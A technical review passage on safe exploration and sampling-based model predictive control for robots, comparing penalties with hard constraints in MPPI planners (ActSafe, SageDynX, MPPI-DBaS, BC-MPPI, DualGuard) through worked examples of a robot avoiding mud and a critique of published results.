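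where $T$ is the length of the episode, $\sigma_w$ is the size of the random noise in the motion, and the numerator limits how far the change of action can shift the next state. A detour around the mud takes about 165 steps. With noise of 1 cm per step, an extra cost of 1.5 allows the new policy to shift each next state by only about half a micrometre. As and colleagues acknowledge that this version is difficult to implement for continuous states and actions.

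The ActSafe theorem guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that every episode stays within the budget in expectation and that after a finite number of episodes ActSafe finds a policy close to the best one that such expansion can reach. This probability covers the whole of learning, however long it lasts. The number of episodes can be enormous, however, because the bound on it grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length $T$, so doubling $T$ multiplies the bound by at least 64.

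The budget $d$ limits only an average, but if it were set to zero for more safety, no policy would qualify for the starting set. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size, so every policy has some chance, however small, of ending up in the mud.

The practical version drops $D$ and accepts any policy that meets the budget under every plausible model. As and colleagues tested it with Gaussian processes on a simulated pendulum and on a cart balancing a pole, with ten episodes of exploration each. The planner, a variant of CEM, enforced the budget by heavily penalizing any predicted excess. To approximate the worst plausible model, it simulated each action sequence several times and used the highest cost.

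ActSafe incurred no safety cost during learning, while a version that planned with only the average prediction and a method that explored without constraints both incurred some. This suggests that a soft constraint in a sampling-based planner can keep learning safe if the planner is pessimistic enough about its model. ActSafe's caution left it with a lower final reward than the other two.

For tasks where the robot sees only camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and the planner with a learned policy. They added the ensemble's disagreement to the safety cost, much as CAP does, with a weight they chose by hand. They considered it impractical to keep an untrained network safe without prior knowledge, so the first 200,000 of 5 million steps (200 episodes of 1,000 steps each) were a warm-up in which safety didn't count.

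After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraint far less than three other methods on simulated navigation tasks, but received slightly less reward than the best of them. The safety budget was 25 per episode, so if each step in a hazard uses 1 unit, an episode with 25 such steps still counts as safe. The 2024 paper on log-barrier optimization, which describes a precursor of ActSafe, acknowledges that many real applications need safety in every state instead.

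Restricting exploration didn't always slow it down. On a cart-and-pole task with rare rewards, ActSafe learned enough from 1 million steps of exploration, whereas the unconstrained explorer needed 1.25 million. ActSafe found the rewarding states sooner because it had a smaller region to search, according to As and colleagues.

### Exploring without resets

ActSafe assumes that every episode starts afresh, so somebody has to carry the robot back to the start. Without resets, the robot needs a plan that both avoids the mud and leaves it able to drive back. Suppose the ground slopes down towards the mud, and the wheels grip well enough to stop at 1.43 m but not to climb back. The robot is unharmed but stuck, and it learns nothing more. The problem is worse for a drone, which can't switch off its motors in flight and wait.

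Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, therefore require every plan to end in a known control-invariant set, whichever plausible model is true. In the field, this set could be the first half metre of tested ground. The robot must always have a safe way back there, but doesn't have to take it. After making an informative measurement, it can plan again from where it is.

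A robot with an inaccurate model can't be sure of reaching the state it wants to learn about, but Prajapat and colleagues show that it learns something anyway. If the real path stays close to the predicted one, the robot collects data near the uncertain state. If the path departs from the prediction, the robot measures the model's error along the way.

The argument rests on a bound. If every one-step error, including noise, is at most $e$, then after $h$ steps the two paths are no farther apart than

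$$e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{h-1}),$$

where $L$ limits how much a single step can magnify a difference between two states. A larger gap proves that some error exceeded $e$. For errors of 1 mm over 56 steps, the bound is 5.6 cm if $L=1$ but 2.1 m if $L=1.1$. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for systems that amplify small errors, and Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends exponentially on the horizon when $L$ exceeds 1.

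Their theorem is stricter than ActSafe's in one respect, because it guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that the system respects its limits at every step, not just on average over an episode. The guarantee requires bounded noise. Exploration ends after a finite number of rounds, by which time the robot can verify every safe plan connected to the ones it started with, except those that run too close to a limit.

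The theorem doesn't cover safe plans that can be reached from the starting set only by going through unsafe ones. The two detours around the mud are connected by safe plans, because the robot can shorten the left detour until it hardly moves and then gradually lengthen the right one. But if a robot can clear a ditch only by taking a ramp at high speed, every slower attempt lands in the ditch, and safe exploration will never discover the jump.

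Exploring every safe plan would waste time if the robot only needs to reach a goal. The full algorithm, SageDynX, therefore stops exploring when the best reward that any plausible model allows is close to the reward that a safe plan is sure to earn under all plausible models. Like MPPI, it uses random samples, but it samples possible dynamics instead of actions and optimises one plan to be safe under all the sampled dynamics.

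Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated drone and a simulated racing car, each following a reference path. They measured regret as the distance between the vehicle and where a controller with perfect knowledge of the dynamics would have put it. SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of two alternatives: a planner that never learned, and one that explored for 500 or 1,000 steps before attempting the task. Computing a control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time use. The results are good evidence that safe exploration can be efficient, but regret doesn't measure how often the system broke its limits.

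### A permitted rate of violations

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Gautam et al., 2021) allows a small risk at each step. A learned policy proposes a Gaussian distribution over actions, and a planner changes it as little as possible to keep the probability of an unsafe state below $\epsilon$ at each step of the plan. The probability that the plan ends outside a control-invariant set must also be below $\epsilon$.

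Over $T$ training steps, the expected number of unsafe states is then at most $\epsilon T$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is up to 1,000 expected unsafe states in a million steps. In the experiments by Pfrommer and colleagues, an episode lasted at most 250 steps and ended at the first violation, so this limit would allow one failure for every four full-length episodes.

The experiments used $\epsilon = 0.01$, for which the bound is 10,000 unsafe states in a million steps, or one per 100 steps. That rate would be enough to cut every episode short, but a simulated drone trained for a million steps without a violation.

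The main reason is probably a buffer that the bound doesn't account for. The planner limited tilt to 0.45 radians, and Pfrommer and colleagues shrank that limit slightly further, but an episode ended only at 0.5. The drone could therefore exceed the planner's limit and recover before it reached 0.5. Pfrommer and colleagues also reported only the 5 best-performing of 10 runs, so the result doesn't rule out violations in the other five.

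A designer who wants to expect no more than 0.05 unsafe states in a million steps must lower $\epsilon$ from 0.001 to $5\times10^{-8}$. This reduces expected violations by a factor of 20,000, but for a single straight boundary it only increases the distance the planner must keep from 3.1 to 5.3 standard deviations.

But such small probabilities can be trusted only if the planner knows the distribution exactly. Here it does, because the dynamics are linear and known in advance, and the only randomness is the noise in the policy's own actions. The method therefore shows how to try random actions safely when the model is known to be correct, but not how to do so when the model might be wrong.

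### Certifying actions with an ensemble

Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, start without a dynamics model but with data from a safe controller. The controller can be bad at the task as long as it keeps the system stable in a small region. For each of four simulated tasks, it supplied 8,000 samples, which would take 160 seconds to collect at 50 samples a second.

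Gronauer and colleagues trained five networks on this data. When the learning policy proposes an action, a planner looks for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposal and is safe according to all five. Each network predicts a path surrounded by a tube, which represents its uncertainty. Every tube must stay within the limits and end in a terminal set of states considered safe. If the planner finds no such sequence, the system continues with the last sequence that passed.

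The terminal set controls how fast the robot explores. Gronauer and colleagues estimate it as the convex hull of earlier states from which the planner found an acceptable sequence. The convex hull is the smallest convex region containing all of those states. If the robot in the field had driven safely on both sides of the mud, the hull would include the mud. Their method avoids this by requiring the permitted states to form a convex region, so it excludes fields with an obstacle in the middle.

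They also delay each enlargement of the set by several rounds of training. A longer delay led to fewer violations but lower reward. If the set grows too slowly, the new data contain little information, and if it grows too fast, the robot may be unable to get back.

The method had far fewer violations than most of the five learning methods it was compared with, but didn't eliminate them. Balancing a pole on a cart was especially hard because, as the set grows, it soon includes states from which the controller can't yet recover. When Gronauer and colleagues added a rough physical model with parameters 20% off, violations fell about tenfold, to zero on the pendulum and nearly zero on the drone.

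In most cases, the planner failed to find an acceptable sequence in at most 2% of steps, but in the worst case, with a two-jointed arm, it failed in about 39%. After several failures in a row, it replaced its hard constraints with large penalties.

### What the robot must know beforehand

All of these guarantees assume some of the knowledge that exploration is supposed to provide. In the braking example, the designer assumed that the overrun changes by at most 50 cm per metre. Suppose it actually increases by 1 m per metre beyond 1.13 m. The robot's measurements on the first trip cannot reveal this mistake, so on the second trip it brakes at 1.34 m, slides 26 cm and ends up about 10 cm inside the mud.

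ActSafe and SageDynX make a more general assumption of the same kind. Both need a limit on how irregular the dynamics are, and SageDynX needs the limit's value to calculate its error bound. If the designer sets the limit too high, the robot explores more slowly than necessary, but if it is too low, the safety guarantee no longer holds. Gronauer and colleagues assume outright that their ensemble is accurate enough to capture the real motion. They call this a very strong assumption, since a model is accurate only where it has data.

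Proponents reply that no method can do without such assumptions. Measurements on one patch of ground can't be used to predict the next unless some assumption connects the two, and As and colleagues call safe exploration without any assumptions an ill-posed problem. The designer also needs to know much less at the start than the robot knows at the end. For example, it is far easier to supply a limit on how quickly the slip changes than the slip at every point, and a controller that keeps a drone hovering is far simpler than one that flies it well.

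A simulator can supply some of this knowledge. In one experiment, As and colleagues let ActSafe explore one version of a navigation task for 300,000 steps, then changed the motors and the friction of the floor. ActSafe adapted safely when it used pessimism and an optimiser designed to stay inside the constraints, but not always without them. The simulator therefore doesn't have to be exact, but the planner has to be pessimistic enough to allow for its errors.

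This answers the objection that the approach is circular, but the assumptions are still hard to check on a real machine, where a limit on irregularity is usually an educated guess. Getting the starting knowledge may also have involved some failures. Gronauer and colleagues say that a designer can find a safe controller in a few attempts by trial and error, and ActSafe's warm-up allowed 200 episodes without a safety requirement. If the robot sinks the first time it enters the mud, those attempts must happen in a simulator or on ground with no mud.

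## Whether a large penalty acts as a constraint

The guarantees for safe exploration depend on knowledge that a designer may not have, such as a limit on how irregular the dynamics are. A large penalty needs only a way to recognise the danger zone, so it would be convenient if it worked as well as a constraint. Fuke, Endo and colleagues (2024) say in *Towards Local Minima-free Robotic Navigation* that large penalties in MPPI turn soft constraints into hard ones.

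A large enough penalty acts almost like a constraint on a single rollout, because it excludes from the average any rollout that enters the mud. But the robot executes the average, which the penalty controls only indirectly.

### The ratio of penalty to temperature

Suppose the penalty $P$ applies once to any rollout that enters the mud. It multiplies the rollout's weight by $\exp(-P/\lambda)$, so its effect depends only on the ratio of $P$ to the temperature $\lambda$. A penalty of 1.2 at a temperature of 0.3 has the same effect as a penalty of 400,000 at a temperature of 100,000, if the task costs grow in the same proportion.

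Take 100 rollouts with equal task costs, of which 99 cross the mud and one goes around it. If $P/\lambda = 4$, each crossing rollout has less than 2% of the clean one's weight, but together the 99 still have

$$\frac{99\,e^{-4}}{1+99\,e^{-4}} \approx 64\%$$

of the total. If the clean rollout passes 55 cm to the left of the mud's centre and the others go through the middle, the average passes about 20 cm to the left of the centre, which is in the mud. (This assumes that averaging the actions roughly averages the paths, as it does for gentle turns.)

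A ratio of 7 cuts the crossing rollouts' share to 8%, and a ratio of 10 cuts it to 0.4%. The ratio doesn't have to grow much when clean rollouts are rarer. To hold the share at 1%, it must be 9.2 with 99 crossing rollouts for each clean one, and 11.5 with 999. If crossing the mud also lowers the task cost by $\Delta$, the ratio must be higher by $\Delta/\lambda$. Practitioners use penalties that give ratios far above these values, so a penalty that is too small is seldom the problem.

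A modest penalty can still fail if the temperature changes. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025) describes a planner that updates its temperature while the robot drives. That planner rejects risky rollouts outright. But if a planner used a penalty of 1.2 instead and raised its temperature from 0.3 to 3, the crossing rollouts' share of the total weight would rise from 64% to over 98%.

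### When every rollout enters the mud

If all the rollouts enter the mud and incur the same penalty, the normalisation cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{-(S_k+P)/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-(S_j+P)/\lambda}} = \frac{e^{-S_k/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-S_j/\lambda}}.$$

If every rollout incurs the same penalty, the weights are the same for a penalty of a million as for no penalty. If the penalty applies at each step spent in the danger zone, only the part that all the rollouts share cancels.

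According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a planner that gives invalid rollouts zero weight must use a fallback when none is valid. With a finite penalty, the weights still add up to one even when every rollout is invalid, so the resulting plan looks like any other. A designer can detect this failure by checking the lowest rollout cost. If the task cost can't exceed 100 and the penalty is 100,000, a lowest cost of 100,000 or more means that every rollout was invalid.

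The planner in *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* always includes one rollout with zero velocity, which helps it brake when all the other rollouts fail. This adds almost no computation and works well for a slow robot that is still outside the danger zone. A fast vehicle can't stop immediately, so its braking rollout may also end in the danger zone.

### When clean rollouts are rare

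Suppose the current plan leads through the middle of the mud, and the noise spreads the rollouts sideways with a standard deviation of about 15 cm by the time they get there. A rollout must be 50 cm off course to miss the mud, which happens about once in 1,000 tries. The chance that 1,000 rollouts include no clean one is then

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%.$$

The chance that they include exactly one is also about 37%. With a huge penalty, that rollout gets all the weight, and the planner adds all of the rollout's noise to the plan. An average over 100 equally good rollouts would have a tenth as much noise. In the simulations by Fuke and colleagues, the noise in the turning command had a standard deviation of 1 rad/s, but the robot could turn at no more than 0.5 rad/s. Around a straight plan, a single rollout would therefore command a left or right turn at the maximum rate in about 62% of its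 steps.

A lower penalty doesn't solve this. It smooths the plan only by giving weight back to rollouts that cross the mud.

The usual measure of this concentration is the effective sample size, $1/\sum_k w_k^2$. According to *Laguerre-MPPI* (2026), it equals the number of rollouts when all weights are equal and 1 when one rollout has all the weight. *Variance-Reduced Model Predictive Path Integral via Quadratic Model Approximation* (2026) reports a value of 1.1 out of 100 for ordinary MPPI on a small test problem with a narrow valley of low cost. Sampling guided by a quadratic approximation of the cost raised it to 23.4.

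A low effective sample size isn't a failure in itself. In an experiment in *Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026), it averaged about 0.3% of 500 rollouts, or 1.5 rollouts, and the system still converged. However, the system was linear, and the experiment measured convergence, not avoidance of a danger zone. MPPI can also recover near obstacles, because once it finds a clean rollout, it samples around that rollout at the next decision, so more of the new rollouts are likely to be clean. This probably explains much of MPPI's practical success with large penalties.

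Wider sampling can help much more than extra rollouts. If the sideways spread doubles to 30 cm, nearly one rollout in 10 misses the mud. Getting as many clean rollouts with the narrower spread would take about 100,000 rollouts instead of 1,000. *DBaS-Log-MPPI* (2025) describes a trade-off in which a narrow spread allows fine comparisons between similar plans but can miss the way through a tight gap, which a wide spread is more likely to find.

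### Two safe routes with an unsafe average

Even if every rollout avoids the danger zone, their average may cross it, as with the two detours around the mud. Such routes belong to different homotopy classes. *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026) explains that this means one can't be deformed into the other without crossing the obstacle. Raising the penalty has no effect, since neither route incurs it.

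Suppose half the rollouts pass 55 cm to the left of the mud's centre and half pass 55 cm to the right. Their weighted average clears the mud only if one side has more than 95% of the weight. At a temperature of 0.3, the routes on that side would have to be about 90 cm shorter than those on the other. At 0.05, a difference of 15 cm would be enough.

*Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* accepts this risk on the grounds that the robot executes only the first action before replanning, and that the symmetry eventually breaks. This is reasonable for a slow robot with room to turn, but a vehicle moving at 10 m/s may run out of room before the planner settles on one side.

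One remedy is to sample from a mixture of two Gaussians, so that one can follow the left route and the other the right. *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation--Maximization* tested this on a simulated car among obstacles. With one update per action, the planner rejected 51% of samples from the mixture and 56% from a single Gaussian. With five updates, the single Gaussian was marginally better, with 45.7% rejected against 46.1%. The mixture had a clearer advantage when an obstacle grew after the planner had begun to favour the right side. With the mixture, which still included the left route, the planner switched to the left, but with the single Gaussian it stayed on the right.

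### No warning before the edge

A danger-zone indicator is zero everywhere outside the mud, so a rollout that passes 1 cm from the edge gets the same safety penalty as one that passes 1 m away. Wang, Cheng and Tao (2025), in *MPPI-DBaS*, point out that such a penalty gives no information about risk until a rollout violates the constraint. The planner therefore ranks rollouts that stay out of the mud only by how well they do the task, which tends to favour those that cut close to the edge.

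A large indicator penalty can also leave the robot stuck. Suppose a ditch 4 m long and 1 m across lies at right angles to the route, and the robot has stopped at the middle of its near edge, 2.5 m from the goal. The robot can drive at most 1.4 m in one rollout. Driving that far along the edge would leave it 2.87 m from the goal, so standing still has a lower cost. The robot would have to drive 2 m sideways and more than 1 m forward to end closer to the goal than it started, which would take over 6 seconds, more than twice the planning horizon. The robot is stuck in a local minimum, where every lower-cost position is too far away to reach in one rollout.

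Fuke and colleagues tested this with rectangular obstacles of three widths and 24 starting states for each. A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal within 50 seconds without a collision. One planner added a cost term that pushed the robot away from the local minimum, and another followed a route from A*, a standard search algorithm that needs a complete map.

| Planner | Horizon | Narrow obstacle | Medium | Wide | Computing time per decision |
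|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | 5 s | 100% | 67% | 21% | 0.04–0.05 s |
| MPPI | 15 s | 100% | 92% | 42% | 0.13 s |
| MPPI with repulsive term | 5 s | 100% | 96% | 88% | 0.05 s |
| MPPI with A* route | 5 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.25–0.57 s |

Tripling the horizon helped, but the robot still failed more than half the time at the wide obstacle, and each decision took longer than the 0.1-second time step. The repulsive term needed much less computation, but it made the paths 22–23% longer than the A* routes, and the planner had to be given the location of the local minimum. When Fuke and colleagues gave it the wrong location, the robot didn't reach the goal.

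These failures aren't a reason to prefer a hard constraint, because a planner with the same distance cost and short horizon would also stop at the edge if a hard constraint kept it out of the ditch. Both planners stop because of how they measure progress towards the goal, and both need a better route.

### Barrier states in the cost

A graded penalty gives the warning that an indicator lacks. MPPI-DBaS uses a graded cost outside the danger zone. Like SC-MPPI, it adds a barrier state $\beta$ to the model, but it uses $\beta$ in the cost instead of in feedback that steers each rollout. The state follows

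$$\beta_{t+1} = B(h(x_{t+1})) - \gamma\,\bigl(B(h(x_d)) - \beta_t\bigr),$$

where $h$ is positive outside the danger zone, $B$ goes to infinity as $h$ approaches zero, $x_d$ is the target and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Part of the cost of a near miss therefore carries over to later steps. The planner adds up $\beta$ along the rollout and multiplies the sum by a weight.

For the mud, $h$ could be the squared distance from the centre minus the squared radius, in square metres, and $B$ could be $1/h$. Then $B$ is 1.3 at 1 m from the centre, 9 at 60 cm and 99 at 51 cm. The planner would begin to favour routes with more clearance well before any rollout touched the edge.

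MPPI-DBaS also adjusts how widely it samples. It multiplies the noise covariance by $0.4\ln(e + C_B)$, where $C_B$ is the barrier cost of the current plan. The factor is 0.4 when $C_B$ is zero, 1.9 when it is 100 and 3.7 when it is 10,000. The rollouts therefore spread out near obstacles, where clean ones are rare, and stay close together in open space.

Wang and colleagues simulated a car following a path through closely spaced obstacles at a target speed of 5 m/s. MPPI-DBaS succeeded in all 20 runs. Standard MPPI with an indicator penalty succeeded once, stopped short 11 times and collided 8 times. The difference is too large to be chance, but the planners differed in both cost and sampling, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. Both planners also used a hand-written model of the car's motion, so the test doesn't cover learned models.

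Wang and colleagues claim that the barrier state ensures strict constraint satisfaction. Their theorem shows only that the system is safe if and only if $\beta$ stays finite, and MPPI's averaging doesn't guarantee that it will. Two detours on opposite sides of the mud can have equal barrier costs, and their average still goes through the mud. MPPI-DBaS simulates the averaged plan only after sending the first action to the motors, and it uses the result to set the next noise level. It also smooths the averaged plan with a filter, so the robot executes a sequence that the planner didn't check. The barrier cost rises before the robot reaches the danger zone, but it is still a penalty with a weight to tune.

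### What more samples can guarantee

Lei, Nešić and Pu (2026), in *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI*, separate two errors. MPPI's plan $u_K$ from $K$ rollouts differs from $u_\infty$, the plan it would compute from infinitely many, and $u_\infty$ differs from the best plan $u^*$. They assume exact, deterministic dynamics and limits on actions, and they represent obstacles only as a cost.

For the error from a limited number of rollouts, they need only a bounded cost, so the result covers indicator penalties. Let $n$ be the number of commands in a plan, $u_{\max}$ the largest command and $C$ an upper limit on the cost of a rollout. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

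$$\|u_K-u_\infty\| \le 4u_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{n}{K\delta}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2} \le 4u_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{n}{K\delta}}\,\exp\left(\frac{C^2}{2\lambda^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the cost-weighted distribution is from the one that the planner samples.

The exponential form is useless with a large penalty because $C$ includes $P$. For a plan with 56 steps, two commands per step and a $\delta$ of 5%, keeping the whole plan's error below $u_{\max}$ takes over 300 billion rollouts if $C/\lambda$ is 4 and about $10^{48}$ if it is 10.

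The form with $\chi^2$ is more informative. Suppose a share $s$ of the rollouts is clean. If all task costs are equal and the penalty is huge, then $1+\chi^2 = 1/s$, so the error depends on $Ks$, the expected number of clean rollouts, and not on the size of the penalty. Reaching the same accuracy takes about 36,000 clean rollouts, or 36 million in total if one in 1,000 is clean. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and MPPI often works with far fewer rollouts.

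More samples only bring the plan closer to $u_\infty$, however, which may itself be unsafe. With two equally good detours, $u_\infty$ goes straight through the mud at any temperature. To relate $u_\infty$ to the best plan, Lei and colleagues prove that

$$\|u_\infty-u^*\| \le R + \frac{2\sqrt{n}\,u_{\max}}{p(r)}\exp\left(-\frac{G(R)-Lr}{\lambda}\right).$$

Here $R$ is any distance and $r$ is a smaller one. $G(R)$ is the least extra cost of any plan at least $R$ away from the best plan, $p(r)$ is the probability that a sampled plan lands within $r$ of the best plan, and $L$ limits how fast the cost can change with the commands. If $Lr$ is less than $G(R)$, the second term shrinks to zero as the temperature falls.

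This result requires a single best plan, so it doesn't cover the tie between two detours. It also requires a finite $L$, which rules out an indicator penalty because the cost jumps at the edge of the danger zone. A designer could replace the jump with a steep ramp, but $L$ would then grow with the penalty, and a larger penalty would weaken the theorem's guarantee. A penalty ten times larger would require an $r$ about ten times smaller, and with 112 commands $p(r)$ would shrink by a factor of roughly $10^{112}$.

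Lei and colleagues also prove that the system reaches a region around its target within a finite time, with any chosen probability below 1. The designer must first make the horizon long enough, then the temperature low enough, and then the number of samples large enough for that horizon and temperature. The horizon of the robot behind the ditch is too short. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system avoids obstacles on the way. *Semi-global Convergence and Finite-Sample Error Bounds for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) gives another high-probability result under different assumptions, but it too describes convergence towards a single best plan.

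In simulations of a four-link arm in a narrow passage, Lei and colleagues found that the sampling error fell roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it took four times as many. Lower temperatures brought $u_\infty$ closer to the best plan but generally increased the sampling error. Using a huge penalty and a low temperature to get a constraint therefore generally takes more samples to reach the same error.

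### Executing a rollout instead of the average

The planner can avoid the averaging problem by executing the best clean rollout. It has already simulated that exact sequence of actions, so the sequence is safe if the model is right. But the robot's motion then includes the rollout's full noise, and the best rollout may go left at one decision and right at the next. Sampling around the last executed rollout reduces this switching.

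A compromise is to average only rollouts that follow similar routes. Patrick and Bakolas group the rollouts before averaging, which adds little computing time, but the result depends heavily on the settings of the grouping algorithm. They recommend settings that keep each group below 20% of the rollouts. *A Multimodal Stochastic Planning Approach for Navigation and Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) discards rollouts that violate a constraint, groups the rest by the states they pass through and updates each group separately. If every rollout violates a constraint, it keeps them all and adds a penalty for the number of violations. The planner in *Unified Generation-Refinement Planning* (2025) starts from several candidate plans, improves the best ones in separate MPPI runs and executes the result with the lowest cost.

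Grouping rollouts makes an unsafe average less likely, but an algorithm that groups them by distance can still put a left and a right detour together if the obstacle is small. An existing planner, MM-MPC, instead fixes the side on which it passes each obstacle and solves a separate problem for every combination of sides, which means 4 problems for two obstacles and 16 for four. *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* trains its planner, SideNet-MPC, to choose the sides by imitating MM-MPC.

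A safeguard that needs less computation is to simulate the averaged plan once before executing it, which adds one rollout to the 1,000 the planner has already computed. If the averaged plan enters the mud, the planner can instead execute the best rollout that avoids it. If every rollout enters the mud, the planner needs a fallback, as a planner with a hard constraint does.

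## What direct comparisons of penalties and constraints found

A fair test would run the same planner twice, with the same robot, model and number of rollouts, and change only how it avoids the danger zone. Three studies come close to this, but in two of them the planners' names don't reliably indicate whether they use penalties or constraints. Only one of the studies uses a learned dynamics model for planning.

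### A constraint layer that is a penalty

The worst result for penalties comes from *BC-MPPI* (Ezeji, Ziegltrum and colleagues, 2025), in which a simulated quadrotor flew past 3 to 15 obstacles to reach a target. In the hardest runs, the obstacles moved, and their paths and the target changed at random.

Ezeji and colleagues compared three planners. MPPI-penalty adds 1,000 to the cost for a violation. What they call classic MPPI discards unsafe rollouts. BC-MPPI keeps every rollout but multiplies its weight by a neural network's estimate of the probability that the rollout meets the constraints. MPPI-penalty never reached the target, even with few obstacles, and its collisions rose quickly as the number of obstacles grew. BC-MPPI reached the target in every scenario. They conclude that penalties alone can't enforce hard safety requirements.

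But BC-MPPI also uses a penalty. For a rollout with cost $S$,

$$p\,e^{-S/\lambda} = e^{-(S-\lambda\log p)/\lambda},$$

so multiplying the weight by $p$ is the same as adding $-\lambda\log p$ to the cost. With several constraints, the planner adds one such term for each. At a temperature of 0.3, a rollout with a 50% chance of being safe incurs a penalty of 0.21, and one with a 1% chance incurs 1.38. These are small penalties. Take the earlier example of 99 rollouts that cross the mud and one that goes around it, all with equal task costs. If the network is 99% sure that each of the 99 is unsafe, they still have half of the total weight. Cutting their share to 1% requires a feasibility probability of about 1 in 10,000.

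One advantage of this penalty over a fixed one is that it grows with the temperature, so raising the temperature doesn't weaken it. A drawback is that lowering the temperature makes the savings from a shortcut count for more, while $p$ stays the same. Going straight through the mud saves 0.19 m. At a temperature of 0.3, the detour gets more weight once the straight route's feasibility probability falls below 53%, but at 0.05 that probability has to fall below about 2%.

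Ezeji and colleagues write that the planner also suppresses rollouts the network is uncertain about, but their formula does this only weakly. The network predicts a constraint value with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, where a positive value means a violation. The feasibility probability is $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, the probability is about 0.00003 and the rollout has almost no weight. If $\sigma$ is 10, the probability rises to 46%. As $\sigma$ grows further, the probability approaches 50%, so complete uncertainty only halves the weight. A robot on unfamiliar ground would therefore get less protection from this network than from the uncertainty margins described earlier, which grow as the data become sparser.

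The network predicted violations poorly. Ezeji and colleagues trained it on a set of 1,000 simulated rollouts, some of which they held out for testing. On the test rollouts it had an $R^2$ of 0.08, meaning that it explained 8% of the variation in the violation measure. Its inputs were the quadrotor's state and the planned commands, but not the positions of the obstacles, which may be why it did so poorly.

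A network this weak would give most rollouts similar probabilities if its error estimates were accurate. If the limit lay near the average prediction, the probabilities would typically range from 38% to 62%, so the weights would differ by less than a factor of two. It's hard to see how such a small difference could explain why one planner always reaches the target and another never does.

More likely, something was wrong with the penalty version. A robot with too weak a penalty usually reaches its target by cutting through obstacles. This one didn't arrive, so either the collisions stopped it or the fault lay outside the penalty weight, for example in the task cost. Ezeji and colleagues tested only one weight. The published formula also adds up the gaps along three axes to get the distance to an obstacle, then subtracts the radius. Inside a spherical obstacle, the result is negative in only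 about a third of the volume, so a planner that follows the formula as written would add no penalty in the rest.

Other evidence suggests that this baseline doesn't represent penalty methods well. In *COSMIK-MPPI*, Gursoy, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm that had to move an object past obstacles, including a dense ring of them. Plain MPPI, with a penalty that grew with the intrusion into a safety margin, completed all five scenarios that had a solution. In a sixth scenario, a long box blocked the way completely, and the penalty planner pushed the arm 0.9 cm into it. A version that discounted a rollout's later rewards once the rollout came too close to an obstacle stayed about 5 cm away. The penalty failed only where the task conflicted directly with safety, which is where advocates of constraints would expect it to fail.

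The comparison between BC-MPPI and classic MPPI is more informative, because both planners worked. BC-MPPI kept farther from stationary obstacles when their number was low or moderate, and it had fewer collisions in the most complex scenarios. It also flew a few centimetres closer to the target, but it made fewer decisions per second. If these results hold up, a soft penalty did better than discarding unsafe rollouts. An inconsistency casts doubt on them, however, because Ezeji and colleagues report a rejection rate for BC-MPPI, defined as the share of rollouts discarded before evaluation, but also say that BC-MPPI discards none.

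### Correcting every sampled action

*DualGuard MPPI* (Borquez, Raus and colleagues, 2025) had a much better test. It uses reachability to compute the states from which a collision is unavoidable under the worst disturbance within a known bound, and replaces unsafe sampled actions with safe ones. The cost contains no safety term. After averaging the rollouts, the planner applies the same safety check to the action it is about to execute.

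The main experiment used a simulated car in a 10 m square with 40 round obstacles. The car drove at a constant 2 m/s, so it couldn't stop, and its minimum turning radius was 67 cm. Any dead end too narrow to turn around in was therefore a trap. Borquez and colleagues ran every planner on the same 100 pairs of start and goal points, with a time limit of 20 seconds. The penalty was 10,000 for each step in a forbidden state. Since the squared distance to the goal can't exceed 200 in a square of that size, one forbidden step was penalized at least 50 times as heavily as being far from the goal.

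Each table cell gives the number of runs that reached the goal, followed by the number that collided. The remaining runs ran out of time. "Filter" means the planner corrects only the action it executes.

| Planner | 1,000 rollouts | 250 rollouts | 60 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty inside obstacles | 49 / 50 | 31 / 69 | 11 / 89 |
| Penalty wherever a collision is unavoidable | 72 / 7 | 58 / 27 | 43 / 36 |
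| Penalty inside obstacles, plus filter | 80 / 0 | 81 / 0 | 70 / 0 |
| Penalty wherever a collision is unavoidable, plus filter | 74 / 0 | 69 / 0 | 55 / 0 |
| Shield-MPPI | 83 / 0 | 78 / 1 | 64 / 0 |
| DualGuard | 99 / 0 | 98 / 0 | 96 / 0 |

With 1,000 rollouts, collisions fell from 50 to 7 when the penalty covered not only the obstacles but also every state that leads to one, with the same weight. Most of the plain penalty's failures therefore happened because the danger zone was too small, and the car drove into places that looked free but had no way out.

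The other 7 collisions were probably caused by sampling rather than the danger zone, because the penalty now covered every state from which the car could no longer avoid a collision. With the same penalty, collisions rose to 27 with 250 rollouts and to 36 with 60, which would fit if clean rollouts were sometimes rare or missing. Raising the penalty weight wouldn't have helped with that.

Filtering the executed action eliminated collisions for the planners with penalties, but between 19 and 45 runs in 100 then failed to reach the goal in time, probably because these planners' rollouts don't include the filter. DualGuard applies the same correction inside the rollouts. With 1,000 rollouts, it reached the goal in 99 runs, compared with 80 for the obstacle penalty with a filter. With 60 rollouts, the gap widened to 26 runs. This comparison is the clearest evidence in the three studies for building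 a constraint into the sampling, because both planners had the same filter and neither collided.

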